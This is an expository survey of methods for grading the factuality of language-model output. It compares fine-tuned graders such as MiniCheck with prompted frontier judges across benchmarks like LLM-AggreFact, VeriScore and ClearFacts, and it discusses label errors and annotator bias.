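When the judge worked from memory, it accepted nearly twice as many of InstructGPT's facts as the annotators did, and it ranked PerplexityAI, which searches the web before answering, last instead of first. With the passages, it ranked the systems correctly. These models date from 2022 and 2023, and newer ones contain more factual knowledge, but the prompted judges that Niwa and colleagues tested in 2026 also did much better with the passage that settled the claim than without it.

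Even when given passages, ChatGPT erred as a judge mostly by accepting unsupported facts. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model, combined with a second method that also had to accept each fact, was less accurate on individual facts. Yet it came closer to the human totals for InstructGPT (41.1%) and ChatGPT (58.7%), because it wrongly accepted about as many facts as it wrongly rejected. It was ten points too low for PerplexityAI, whose biographies had fewer errors. A judge can therefore estimate a model's overall error rate well even if it is poor at identifying which statements are wrong, but its estimate may be less accurate for a different model.

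### Grading long answers claim by claim

In FActScore, a model splits each biography into atomic facts, and the judge checks each fact against Wikipedia passages that a search tool retrieves. Every fact counts equally, and the score leaves out biographies that the tested model declined to write.

SAFE, another pipeline from 2024, extends this to other topics and replaces Wikipedia with Google Search. According to *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), SAFE extracts claims with FActScore's prompt, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, and drops irrelevant ones before checking the rest. Song and colleagues object that SAFE extracts far too much, including "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". It also produced four overlapping claims about a museum called Longwood House, the first of which was that Longwood House is a place, so the same information can count several times.

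VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with enough detail to check. The extracting model also receives a few neighboring sentences, so it can replace pronouns with names as it extracts each claim. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query and gives the judge the titles and short snippets of up to ten results.

Human raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons. But the raters were told to choose the list with the least unverifiable content. To save time and money, Song and colleagues had left out SAFE's relevance check, which is meant to remove some of this content, so the result probably exaggerates VeriScore's advantage.

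VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" if the search results either contradict it or are inconclusive, and the second is far more common. Annotators checked 320 claims against the search results and found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. For example, the results didn't settle whether Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, because no snippet mentioned both. A model that writes about obscure subjects may therefore score badly without having made anything up.

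FActScore also rewards models for saying very little, since an answer with one supported fact scores 100%. SAFE and VeriScore correct for this with a measure called F1@K:

$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P + R}, \qquad P = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right)$$

$C$ is the number of claims in the answer, $S$ is the number supported, and $K$ is the number of supported claims needed for full marks on completeness. For biographies, Song and colleagues set $K$ to 26, the median number of claims the tested models produced. A biography with 15 of its 20 claims supported has a precision $P$ of 0.75 and a recall $R$ of 0.58, which gives a score of 0.65. A biography with four claims, all supported, scores 0.27.

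The choice of $K$ is somewhat arbitrary, and it penalizes short answers to questions that don't need long ones. It also varies between papers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5 as the judge, sets $K$ to the median number of *supported* claims. That can only make $K$ smaller and the scores higher, so its results aren't directly comparable with the 2024 ones.

Song and colleagues spent $1,038 grading 400 GPT-4o answers with prompted models, or about $2.60 per answer, so they trained small open models to do the grading instead.

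### Does splitting make the verdicts better?

*MiniCheck* tested whether splitting sentences into separate facts is worth the cost when the judge already has the document. GPT-4 first judged whole sentences, then the facts in each, usually two to four. A sentence passed only if all its facts did. Splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6% and its cost from $107 to $212. The effect of splitting on the fine-tuned graders ranged from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 3.3. Rewriting sentences so that they made sense alone didn't help GPT-4 either, and cost $161.

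One likely reason is that each additional verdict is another chance for a false alarm. If a judge correctly passes 95% of supported facts and its mistakes are independent, it will pass a fully supported sentence with four facts only 81% of the time (0.95 to the fourth power). Splitting helps only if it catches enough additional errors to outweigh these false alarms. In the bridge example, a capable judge can notice the missing truck without a separate check.

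GPT-4 wasn't a reasoning model. A judge that works through each part of a sentence before answering would presumably gain even less from splitting the sentence, but *MiniCheck* predates such judges, so it couldn't test this.

But splitting a sentence into separate facts also shows which part is wrong and allows partial credit for the rest. It can improve the search too, because a query about one fact is more likely to find the right page than a query about four.

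### How AI companies grade their own models

AI companies report a new model's factual errors in its system card, a document that describes how the model was tested. According to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on three sets of questions, which the model had to answer without web search. Each answer was graded correct, incorrect or uncertain, and the main score was the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect.

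Subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones can reverse a ranking. In the 2024 SimpleQA results, GPT-4o got 38.2% of questions right and 60.8% wrong, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which left 35% unanswered, got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong. GPT-4o had more correct answers, but Claude had the higher net score, at −7.2 compared with −22.6. It therefore matters a great deal where the grader draws the line between a wrong answer and an uncertain one.

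OpenAI also tests longer answers to prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. Aigazine reports that for GPT-5.2, the company used a grading model with web access, which found 0.8% of claims incorrect and at least one major error in 5.8% of responses. The second figure is higher mainly because a response usually contains several claims, and one bad claim is enough to count against it.

The cards don't always give enough detail to interpret such figures. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't always properly explain how the company ran its evaluations, which include an internal hallucination benchmark. If the grader's instructions or search access change between two cards, the reported error rate can fall even if the newer model is no more truthful.

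## Which kind agrees better with human labels?

The case for small graders rests largely on a 2024 result from *MiniCheck*, in which a fine-tuned grader with 770 million parameters scored within a point of GPT-4 at checking claims against documents. Newer small graders have scored about as well as much larger models on the same benchmark. Comparisons from 2026 also suggest that training a model to judge usually works better than prompting that same model. But only one of them includes a recent frontier model (one of the most capable available), and that model, which was prompted, did best overall. Nearly all of this evidence concerns grounded factuality.

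### The 2024 benchmark

The MiniCheck paper introduces LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark assembled from ten existing datasets. Each of the roughly 13,000 items in its test set has a document, a claim and a human label of "supported" or "unsupported". In nine of the datasets, language models wrote the claims, and the errors are the models' own rather than planted. The claims in the tenth, WiCE, are sentences that people wrote for Wikipedia.

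The developers used each grader's default threshold instead of tuning one for each dataset, and gave all the large models the same zero-shot prompt. The overall score is the unweighted average of balanced accuracy across the ten datasets, so small datasets count as much as large ones.

These are the results for two fine-tuned graders, AlignScore and the largest of the original MiniCheck models (MiniCheck-FT5), and two prompted judges:

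| Dataset | Source of claims | AlignScore | MiniCheck-FT5 | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries | 52.4 | 69.9 | 65.2 | 66.7 |
| AggreFact-XSum | News summaries | 71.4 | 74.3 | 72.4 | 76.5 |
| TofuEval-MediaS | Dialogue summaries | 69.2 | 73.6 | 74.1 | 71.4 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | Dialogue summaries | 72.6 | 77.3 | 82.4 | 79.9 |
| WiCE | Wikipedia | 66.0 | 72.2 | 75.0 | 80.4 |
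| REVEAL | Answers to queries | 85.3 | 86.2 | 83.8 | 87.8 |
| ClaimVerify | Answers to queries | 69.6 | 74.6 | 69.3 | 67.6 |
| FactCheck-GPT | Answers to queries | 74.3 | 74.7 | 78.8 | 79.9 |
| ExpertQA | Answers to queries | 58.3 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 59.2 |
| LFQA | Answers to queries | 84.5 | 85.2 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| **Average** | | **70.4** | **74.7** | **74.1** | **75.3** |

MiniCheck-FT5 is only 0.6 points behind GPT-4 on average, but 7.0 points ahead on ClaimVerify and 8.2 behind on WiCE. For someone who needs a judge for one kind of text, the closest dataset is a better guide than the average. A larger grader, with 11 billion parameters and trained on entailment data, averaged just 61.0, so size doesn't explain MiniCheck-FT5's success.

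All 18 systems in the comparison did poorly on ExpertQA, whose questions come from experts in various fields. They scored between 52.2 and 60.0, when guessing would score 50. Newer systems have barely improved on this. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists Qwen3-32B, an open general-purpose model, at 60.2. When such different judges all score about the same, the problem is probably in the dataset. Some of its labels may be wrong, or its documents may not contain enough evidence to settle the claims.

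There are two reasons for caution about the tie between MiniCheck-FT5 and GPT-4. The same team built the benchmark and the grader, and designed the grader's training data around difficulties it saw in this kind of claim. Also, a single zero-shot prompt may not have produced the best performance from every large model. However, MiniCheck-FT5 had no training examples from the ten datasets, so it lacked the advantage that trained judges have in most of the later comparisons.

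### Where the leaderboard stands now

The developers later turned LLM-AggreFact into a public leaderboard and added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth. Their undated post, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, reports that Bespoke Labs' 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck had taken first place, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2. Bespoke Labs' *bespoke minicheck* gives MiniCheck's score as 77.4, compared with 71.8 for HHEM-2.1, a similar grader from Vectara.

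General-purpose models have since caught up. *HalluGuard* reports an average of 77.6 for Qwen3-32B over the eleven datasets, level with the Bespoke Labs grader, which has less than a quarter as many parameters. The eleven include RAGTruth, one of the easier datasets, so these averages aren't directly comparable with the 2024 ones. Over the original ten, Qwen3-32B averages 76.7, 1.4 points more than GPT-4.

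The most recent figures come from *GauntletScore* (2026), which compares its system with leaderboard scores last checked on November 15, 2026. The system averages 79.5 across the eleven datasets, which, according to the paper's title, matches the best published checkers. The top score has therefore risen by only about two points since the Bespoke Labs grader led the leaderboard.

Even that gain varies by dataset. GauntletScore combines two readers, which average 77.9 and 77.3 alone. The combined system beats them by 9.3 and 10.7 points on AggreFact-CNN, but scores 3.9 points below the better reader on WiCE. On ExpertQA it scores 60.0. It catches some unsupported claims that a single reading of the whole claim misses, but as a result it also wrongly rejects some supported ones.

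Neither kind of judge clearly leads on this benchmark, and scores vary far more between datasets than between good judges. The labels may also be lowering the scores. If so, the benchmark can no longer reliably distinguish between the best judges.

### Training and prompting models of similar size

Using the same model for both approaches makes the comparison cleaner. Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) did this in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, using four Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In the prompted version, the model receives a document, a question and an answer, and outputs whether the document fails to support the answer.

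In the trained version, the model reads the same texts but writes nothing. Software records numbers from inside the model as it reads, such as how much weight it gives each earlier word, and a simple classifier turns them into a score. The researchers trained the classifier on labeled examples and left the model unchanged, so the method resembles fine-tuning but takes less computation.

They also tested nine other prompted judges with 4 to 9 billion parameters, the best of which was Qwen3.5-9B, and two ready-made fine-tuned graders. The table shows F1 for unsupported answers on three datasets:

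| Judge | RAGTruth QA | HaluBench | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 0.439 | 0.724 | 0.631 |
| Qwen3-4B with trained classifier | 0.566 | 0.776 | 0.674 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, prompted | 0.623 | 0.755 | 0.655 |
| Bespoke Labs' 7B MiniCheck | 0.578 | 0.717 | 0.616 |
| HHEM-2.1 | 0.563 | 0.663 | 0.604 |

With this version of the classifier, training beat prompting the same model in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The two smaller models gained far more than the two larger ones. On RAGTruth QA, the 0.6-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.47 when prompted and 0.87 when trained. AUROC is the chance that a judge gives a random unsupported answer a higher error score than a random supported one, so guessing would score 0.5. The model evidently contained much of the information needed for a verdict, but prompting didn't bring it out.

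The trained 4-billion-parameter version scored about two points higher than the larger Qwen3.5-9B on HaluBench and TRIVIA+ and six points lower on RAGTruth QA. The test sets contain only 150 to 546 groups of related examples, so the two-point leads could easily be due to chance.

The setup of the comparison also favors the trained classifiers. The researchers trained them on examples from each dataset. For the prompted judges, they used labels from those datasets only to choose each judge's threshold and one of four prompts. The prompted judges had to answer in a single word, with their reasoning mode turned off. The ready-made graders, used without further training, agreed with human labels less than Qwen3.5-9B did on all three datasets. So the trained classifiers' advantage probably comes largely from training on the same kind of data.

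A judge can learn shortcuts this way. On the original HaluBench, a simple classifier that saw only the answers, without the documents, reached an AUROC of 0.84. Volodichev and colleagues filtered the dataset before using it. Otherwise, the trained judges could have scored well by recognizing what unsupported answers tend to look like.

A general-purpose model and a small grader can also work together. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, tested a system of this kind called HallDetect:

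1. A general-purpose model with 7 to 9 billion parameters splits a response into separate claims.
2. Software divides the document into chunks at five scales, from the whole document down to sixteenths.
3. An entailment model with 435 million parameters compares each claim with every chunk. The claim's score is the highest probability of entailment minus the highest probability of contradiction.
4. If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect flags the whole response. Otherwise, it combines the scores using a geometric mean, which gives weakly supported claims the most influence.

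If one chunk supports a claim with probability 0.90 and another contradicts it with probability 0.95, the claim scores −0.05. The response then fails even if the document fully supports every other claim.

The researchers compared HallDetect with the same general-purpose models prompted to reason step by step before giving a verdict. On QAGS-CNN/DM, a set of news summaries with human labels, HallDetect's F1 was between 0.734 and 0.771, depending on which model split the responses. The prompted judges scored much lower, at 0.589 for Gemma 2 and 0.321 for Llama 3.1.

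These F1 scores overstate HallDetect's accuracy because it flags so many summaries. With Llama 3.1, it caught every unsupported summary, but 42% of its flags were false alarms. On a test set where half of the summaries were unsupported, a judge that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.67. On TofuEval, where fewer than a quarter of the summaries contain errors, HallDetect's best F1 was 0.362, and nearly four out of five flags were false alarms.

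The prompted judges in the comparison were also weak. All date from 2024, and the researchers had compressed them to four bits per parameter so that they would run on a consumer graphics card. Oukelmoun and colleagues don't claim that HallDetect beats full-size judges, and they didn't compare it with MiniCheck. Their results support using a small entailment model when the only alternative is a compressed general-purpose one, but provide little evidence for choosing between a small grader and a strong prompted judge.

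### Peer reviews and a frontier judge

*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) did include a strong prompted judge. The task was to find statements in peer reviews that the reviewed paper doesn't support. For example, one reviewer wrote that a paper used the language model Phi-3, when it used Phi-2. The task is harder than checking a news summary because the evidence may be anywhere in a long technical paper and the judge has to ignore criticism that is a matter of opinion.

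Real errors of this kind are rare, so the researchers made artificial ones. They had Qwen3-32B rewrite sentences from real reviews according to a list of 205 error types, such as a wrong citation year. They then fine-tuned three models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on the results. (The last of these is larger than most fine-tuned graders.)

When researchers added artificial errors to about half of the test reviews, the models they had fine-tuned on peer reviews classified 84% to 90% of the reviews correctly. A prompted GPT-5.2 classified 58% correctly, and HHEM-2.1 classified 51% correctly, which is no better than guessing. HHEM-2.1 is also a fine-tuned grader, but the researchers didn't train it on peer reviews.

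However, these labels record where Qwen3-32B altered a review, not where a human found an error. The same procedure produced the training and test errors. When the researchers used Mistral or Llama to insert the test errors instead, the fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model's F1 changed by no more than about two points, so it hadn't just learned Qwen's writing habits. But all three models inserted errors using the same list and instructions, so the fine-tuned model could still have learned what this kind of artificial error looks like.

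A prompted Qwen3-32B that received passages from the paper judged individual sentences correctly 73% to 82% of the time, depending on which of three prompts it had. The best prompt included worked examples, and the worst told the model to list supporting and contradicting evidence first. A trained model's lead over a prompted one can therefore depend quite a lot on the prompt.

The more informative test uses authentic reviews. Two experts compared 1,161 real reviews from the NeurIPS 2024 conference with the papers and found 20 with unsupported statements. They worked without seeing any model's verdicts. The fine-tuned models had trained only on artificial errors in reviews from another conference, ICLR 2024. The last column is calculated from the published counts:

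| Judge | Errors found (of 20) | False alarms (of 1,141) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 (0.3%) | 92.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 (22.1%) | 89.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 (33.0%) | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 (29.5%) | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 16 | 264 (23.1%) | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 14 | 388 (34.0%) | 68.0% |

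After fine-tuning, both Qwen models found more errors and raised fewer false alarms. This agrees with what Volodichev and colleagues found. But Claude Opus 4.7, a frontier model from Anthropic with no training for this task, raised only three false alarms. When it flagged a review, it was right 85% of the time, compared with 7% for the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B.

The fine-tuned model found three errors that Claude missed. With only 20 errors in the test, that difference could be chance, and each error changes balanced accuracy by 2.5 points, so Claude's lead on that measure is small too. The difference in false alarms is far too large to be chance. Someone using the fine-tuned model would have to read 272 flagged reviews to find the 20 errors. That may be acceptable if a missed error is very harmful and a person or a stronger model can check the flags, which is how Lin, Yao and colleagues suggest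 using it. The fine-tuned model would be nearly useless by itself for estimating how many reviews contain errors, because it flags 23% of them when the true rate is 1.7%.

Tests on artificial errors had made this model look better than it was. Its false alarm rate was about 13% on altered reviews and 22% on authentic reviews from the same conference. The researchers also checked 200 flagged cases from a larger collection of real reviews and confirmed only 11 as errors. Some false alarms occurred when reviewers repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper they were reviewing.

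For grounded factuality, training is a good way to improve a model small enough to run cheaply, but it doesn't reliably make that model better than a much stronger one with a good prompt. This conclusion depends heavily on one frontier model and 20 errors, and a similar test on ordinary summaries or chatbot answers could give a different result.

### Truthfulness and answer matching

There is much less evidence when the judge has no document. GPT-judge, the grader for TruthfulQA, agreed with its developers on most answers, but only on questions from its own training data. The six prompted judges that Niwa and colleagues tested did poorly when they saw the claim alone. These results don't show that training works better, because the two tests differ in their questions, languages and labels, and the prompted judges hadn't seen any of the claims with their labels before.

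A fair comparison would hold back some of TruthfulQA's questions when training the grader, then have both kinds of judge label the same answers to those questions. A prompted frontier model would probably agree better with the human labels, because a judge that isn't given a source has to know the relevant facts already, and larger models generally know more of them.

On the original questions, the trained grader might well agree with human labels more often, because it has learned its developers' conventions, such as counting "I have no comment" as true. A prompted judge could close some of the gap if its instructions included those rules. Giving it TruthfulQA's reference answers could also help, but it would then mostly be matching answers rather than judging truthfulness from memory.

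A small model can learn to match answers to a reference from examples that each contain a question, a reference answer, a new answer and a verdict. It needs less knowledge than a judge of truthfulness, since the reference supplies the fact. But prompted graders leave little room for improvement on short factual questions. Wei and colleagues disagreed with fewer than 1% of the SimpleQA verdicts they checked, so even a perfect trained matcher could have gained less than one percentage point in agreement with them. The main reason to train one for such questions would be to save money.

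A trained matcher could be more useful where the reference conflicts with what a large model has learned, since Lee and colleagues found that such conflicts badly misled GPT-4o. Training on examples with altered references might teach a small model to compare the answer with the reference instead of relying on what it has learned. But GPT-5 did well on the same test without such training, so a trained matcher would have to do very well to beat the best prompted graders even in these cases.

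## What happens to the ranking when the human labels are corrected?

The comparisons so far count a judge as wrong when it disagrees with a human label, even if the label is wrong. After Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) corrected labels from 14 benchmarks in *Verifying the Verifiers*, Bespoke Labs' 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck fell from second of nine judges to fifth, as three larger prompted models overtook it. However, the researchers' method of finding label errors probably favors large models, which may explain part of the fall.

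### Finding the wrong labels

Seo and colleagues took claims from the eleven LLM-AggreFact datasets and three others: SciFact (scientific claims), Hover (claims that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles), and CoverBench (which includes claims about tables and other structured data). They gave Llama 3.1 405B each claim without its document and discarded any it classified as too vague or subjective to check, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept." They also dropped claims that nearly copied the document. This left 1,749 claims, about half of them labeled as supported.

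Checking a claim by hand took about four minutes, so the researchers used models to narrow the search:

1. Four large models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) each gave a verdict with their reasoning. On 40% of the claims, at least one of them disagreed with the human label.
2. GPT-4o-mini checked whether the reasoning covered the whole claim, whether it fitted the verdict and whether each step was sound. Reasoning for 344 claims passed all three checks.
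3. Two of the paper's authors read each of these claims. They decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the case was debatable.

The annotators changed the label for 117 claims, where both thought the model's reasoning was correct and nothing was debatable. For another 68, they agreed that the model was wrong and kept the label. They classified the remaining 159 as ambiguous. In one of these, a betting company's spokesperson said that an offensive tweet "was a joke, and no offense was meant," and the claim was that the company had apologized.

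Seo and colleagues put the ambiguous claims in a separate set, GrayFacts, and called the rest ClearFacts. The mislabeled and ambiguous claims together make up about 16% of the collection. Seo and colleagues had already filtered the claims and balanced the labels, so they warn against applying that figure to the original benchmarks.

### The new ranking

The table shows macro F1 for MiniCheck and eight prompted judges, which received instructions but no worked examples. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025.

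| Judge | Before corrections (rank) | ClearFacts (rank) | GrayFacts, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reasoning version | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning version | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 (6) | 81.2 (6) | 7.5 |
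| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7 (7) | 79.5 (7) | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 (8) | 78.1 (8) | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 13.5 |

Every judge scored higher on ClearFacts, but MiniCheck gained the least, at 7.8 points. Its exact rank means little because it is tied with Qwen2.5 32B and only half a point, or about eight claims, behind fourth place. The 4.2-point gap to o1 is more meaningful.

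MiniCheck still did well on the kind of text it was built for. It ranked second on the eleven LLM-AggreFact datasets both before and after the corrections, according to the paper's appendix. But its lead over o1 on those datasets shrank from 4.3 points to 1.3, which no longer made up for its poor results on CoverBench and Hover.

The 770-million-parameter MiniCheck came within a point of GPT-4 in 2024 but does much worse on ClearFacts. *SEVA* (2026) reports an F1 of 68.3 for it on that benchmark, compared with 81.2 for the 7-billion-parameter version.

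### Worked examples and multi-step claims

Seo and colleagues also gave the large models nine worked examples, three for each of the labels "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory". Scores rose for 11 of the 12 models. The best model, o1, went from 85.4 to 88.7, and Llama 3.1 8B went from 67.2 to 73.9. The researchers repeated the test on four models with four other sets of examples. GPT-4o, one of the four, scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with the new sets, compared with 83.3 without examples, so the gain didn't depend on a lucky choice of examples.

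The examples may not explain all of the improvement, though, because the instructions changed too. The zero-shot instructions were to accept anything the document strongly implied, while the few-shot instructions were to reject a claim if any information was missing. A fairer test would have used the same instructions in both prompts.

With worked examples, o1 led MiniCheck most clearly on claims that take several steps to check. It scored 75.1 on CoverBench and 85.3 on Hover, while MiniCheck scored 59.3 and 74.9. The appendix gives slightly different figures (78.5 against 60.0, and 87.9 against 76.8), which fit the overall scores better, but the gap is large either way. o1 also beat MiniCheck on CoverBench, Hover, SciFact and the LLM-AggreFact datasets with the original labels, so this result doesn't depend on the corrections.

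One claim in the collection shows why such cases are difficult. According to the claim, the co-founder of ByKolles Racing, the youngest son of Romulus Kolles, used to run the Spyker Formula One team, which became Force India after a sale in 2007. A judge has to identify the co-founder, connect him to Spyker, find out what happened to the team and check whether he was the youngest son. The document never says that he was, and even GPT-4o missed this.

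To teach a small model this skill, Seo and colleagues generated multi-step training examples with Llama 3.1 405B. Llama takes a fact from a Wikipedia article, writes a question about it and answers the question from another article. For example, it might take the fact that computers can execute programs from the article on computers, ask what a computer program is, and find the answer in the article on programs. After several rounds, it combines the facts into a claim that needs all of the articles to support it. The researchers made unsupported examples by removing some of the articles or changing a detail in the claim.

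They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 25,200 of these examples and 57,000 from ANLI, the entailment dataset that also supplied part of MiniCheck's training data. This grader, ClearCheck, scored 83.8 on ClearFacts, while the same model trained on ANLI alone scored 81.1. Most of the improvement came on CoverBench (from 58.5 to 66.0) and Hover (from 75.6 to 81.0). ClearCheck also beat the ANLI-only model by about two points on the original labels, so the improvement wasn't caused by the label corrections.

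The multi-step examples weren't enough by themselves. ClearCheck was trained to give both a bare verdict and a verdict preceded by written reasoning. When the researchers left the reasoning out of training, it scored 80.9, no better than with ANLI alone. With the reasoning included in training, it scored 83.8 whether or not it wrote out its reasoning when judging, so a user can get the same accuracy from the short answer, which takes less compute. It remained well behind o1 with worked examples.

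### Errors that the method could not find

Nobody re-examined the other 1,405 claims. On most of them, all four large models agreed with the human label, so any mistakes that the models shared with the original annotators stayed in the benchmark.

A label could only be corrected to a verdict that at least one of the four large models had given, so a correction could never show that MiniCheck was right when all four were wrong. In one case from the collection, a claim says that a city council approved a plan unanimously, but the transcript records only that the motion carried. The human label correctly rejected the claim, while o3-mini accepted it. If the original annotators and all four large models had accepted it, nobody would have rechecked the label, and a small grader that correctly rejected the claim would have been marked wrong.

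Removing ambiguous claims has the same bias, because a claim could enter GrayFacts only if a large model had disagreed with its label. Large models tend to reach similar verdicts, so most of them would score badly on claims whose labels other large models had rejected, and removing those claims helps them most. This probably explains much of the last column in the table, where o1 scores 9.4 and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B scores 13.5. Seo and colleagues instead suggest that the benchmarks treat ambiguous cases differently. If the scores combined like simple averages, removal alone would have raised o1 to about 79 and MiniCheck to about 78, reversing their order without any label corrections.

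The researchers left the four screening models out of the ranking, since the corrections would have favored those models directly. People made the final decisions and changed a label only when two annotators agreed and neither considered the case debatable. The annotators rejected the models' reasoning in 68 cases, so they weren't simply approving it.

Excluding the screening models removes the most obvious bias, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them, and three of the ranked models belong to the Llama family. Bias toward related models doesn't seem to be the main problem, because models from other developers gained about as much. Qwen2.5 32B rose by 12.3 points and Claude 3.5 Haiku by 11.8, compared with 12.7 for o1.

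A more serious concern is that the screening models and the ranked prompted judges used the same zero-shot instructions, which told them to accept strongly implied claims. MiniCheck 7B has a built-in instruction to check whether the document substantiates all the information in the claim, so it may apply a stricter standard. Most of the corrections must have been lenient, changing "unsupported" to "supported", because the number of unsupported claims fell from about 870 to 693 while the number of supported ones rose slightly, even though 159 ambiguous claims had been removed. Some of MiniCheck's apparent errors may therefore reflect a different standard of support rather than a failure to understand the text.

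Relabeling a random sample of the 1,405 unexamined claims would show how many errors remain. Seo and colleagues say their preliminary experiments suggested there were few. But Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, examined 50 errors that their own fact-checking system made on ClearFacts and found that the main causes included flawed or ambiguous labels. The system's excessive strictness was another. Label errors may also be holding scores down, since two Qwen3.5 models from 2026 scored 86.2 and 87.6 with worked examples in their tests, slightly below o1's result from the year before.

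### Do a model's reasons sway the people checking it?

Seo and colleagues' annotators could also have been influenced by the model-written arguments they read. They assessed a model's reasoning, and their instructions encouraged them to consult ChatGPT in difficult cases, though not to trust it fully. A plausible argument for one side might make a doubtful label look clearly wrong.

The same problem affects *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, which used newer models. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked 235 news summaries from the QAGS-C dataset and 1,600 from SummEval. For each summary, they gave a reason and quoted the first unsupported passage they found, if any. Two of the paper's authors then reviewed all 41 QAGS-C cases where either model disagreed with the original label, and the first 100 of 242 such cases in SummEval.

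These adjudicators saw the original label and both models' reasons and quotations. When they couldn't agree, a majority vote that included one vote from each model decided the label. The adjudicators overturned the original label in 22 of the 41 cases and 78 of the 100. On QAGS-C, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy rose from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%. The gains on SummEval were smaller, at 2.3 and 3.8 points, and rest on the assumption that the 142 unreviewed cases would have turned out like the reviewed ones.

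Here the corrections went in the opposite direction from those in ClearFacts. The share of summaries labeled as unsupported rose from 51.9% to 56.2% on QAGS-C and from 18.4% to an estimated 20.5% on SummEval. Gemini flagged more summaries than GPT-5 Mini, and when Gemini alone disagreed with the label, the adjudicators agreed with it about three-quarters of the time. The explanations that pointed to suspicious passages may have helped adjudicators notice real errors or persuaded them to treat harmless paraphrases as errors. The paper acknowledges that the explanations may have influenced the verdicts, but it had no comparison group of adjudicators who worked without the explanations.

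Experiments on other tasks suggest that a model's suggestions can strongly influence human labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara had 410 people label the themes of community conversations, some with a model's suggestions and some without. The suggestions moved people's labels toward the model's, and the model scored significantly higher when graded against those labels. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), agreement between expert annotators and a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when the experts saw its suggestions. Judging themes is more subjective than judging factual support, so the effect on factuality labels could be smaller.

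*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) studies a task closer to this one. People checking facts relied too much on ChatGPT's explanations, and when an explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who saw only retrieved passages or no evidence. Showing explanations for both sides reduced this overreliance. Adjudicators might make fewer mistakes if they saw the best case for the original label next to the model's case against it.

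Hiding the verdicts is the cleanest way to remove their influence. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used four models to screen 640 items from four factual-consistency datasets. Two of the researchers then judged every disagreement between the models and the original label, without seeing either answer. They still found errors in 6% to 21% of the labels, depending on the dataset. For example, the statement that Hillary Clinton was "the nominee in 2016" had been labeled inconsistent, although the source text said so directly.

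The published rates imply that these blind reviewers overturned the original label in a little under half of the disagreements. Adjudicators who saw the models' reasons did so more often (54% and 78%), as one would expect if reasons are persuasive. But GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are also stronger than the models Nahum and colleagues used, and the datasets differ, so the comparison can't show whether the higher rates come from better reasoning or greater influence on the adjudicators. The blind reviews do show that people find many wrong labels even without a model's influence.

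Correcting the labels also changed this ranking. By AUROC, GPT-4 rose from third to first of nine, while a fine-tuned DeBERTa model fell from second to eighth. Another DeBERTa model, which had extra training on entailment data, fell only from first to second and still had the highest accuracy, at 87% compared with GPT-4's 83%. Both DeBERTa models were trained on uncorrected examples from the same datasets, so they may have learned some of the annotators' mistakes. Nahum and colleagues kept the models used for screening in their ranking, which favors GPT-4. However, GPT-4o was not used to screen these datasets, and its AUROC also rose, from 0.81 to 0.91.

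### Equal scores, different verdicts

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, are more skeptical about rankings of this kind. They compared five judges on LLM-AggreFact, including MiniCheck 7B and GPT-4 Turbo, whose average balanced accuracies differed by about a point (77.4% and 76.2%). But these two judges often flagged different claims. On 5 of 14 datasets, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged. For example, if two judges each flag 60 of 1,000 claims and 40 of those are the same, they agree on 96% of all claims but on only half of the 80 that at least one of them flagged.

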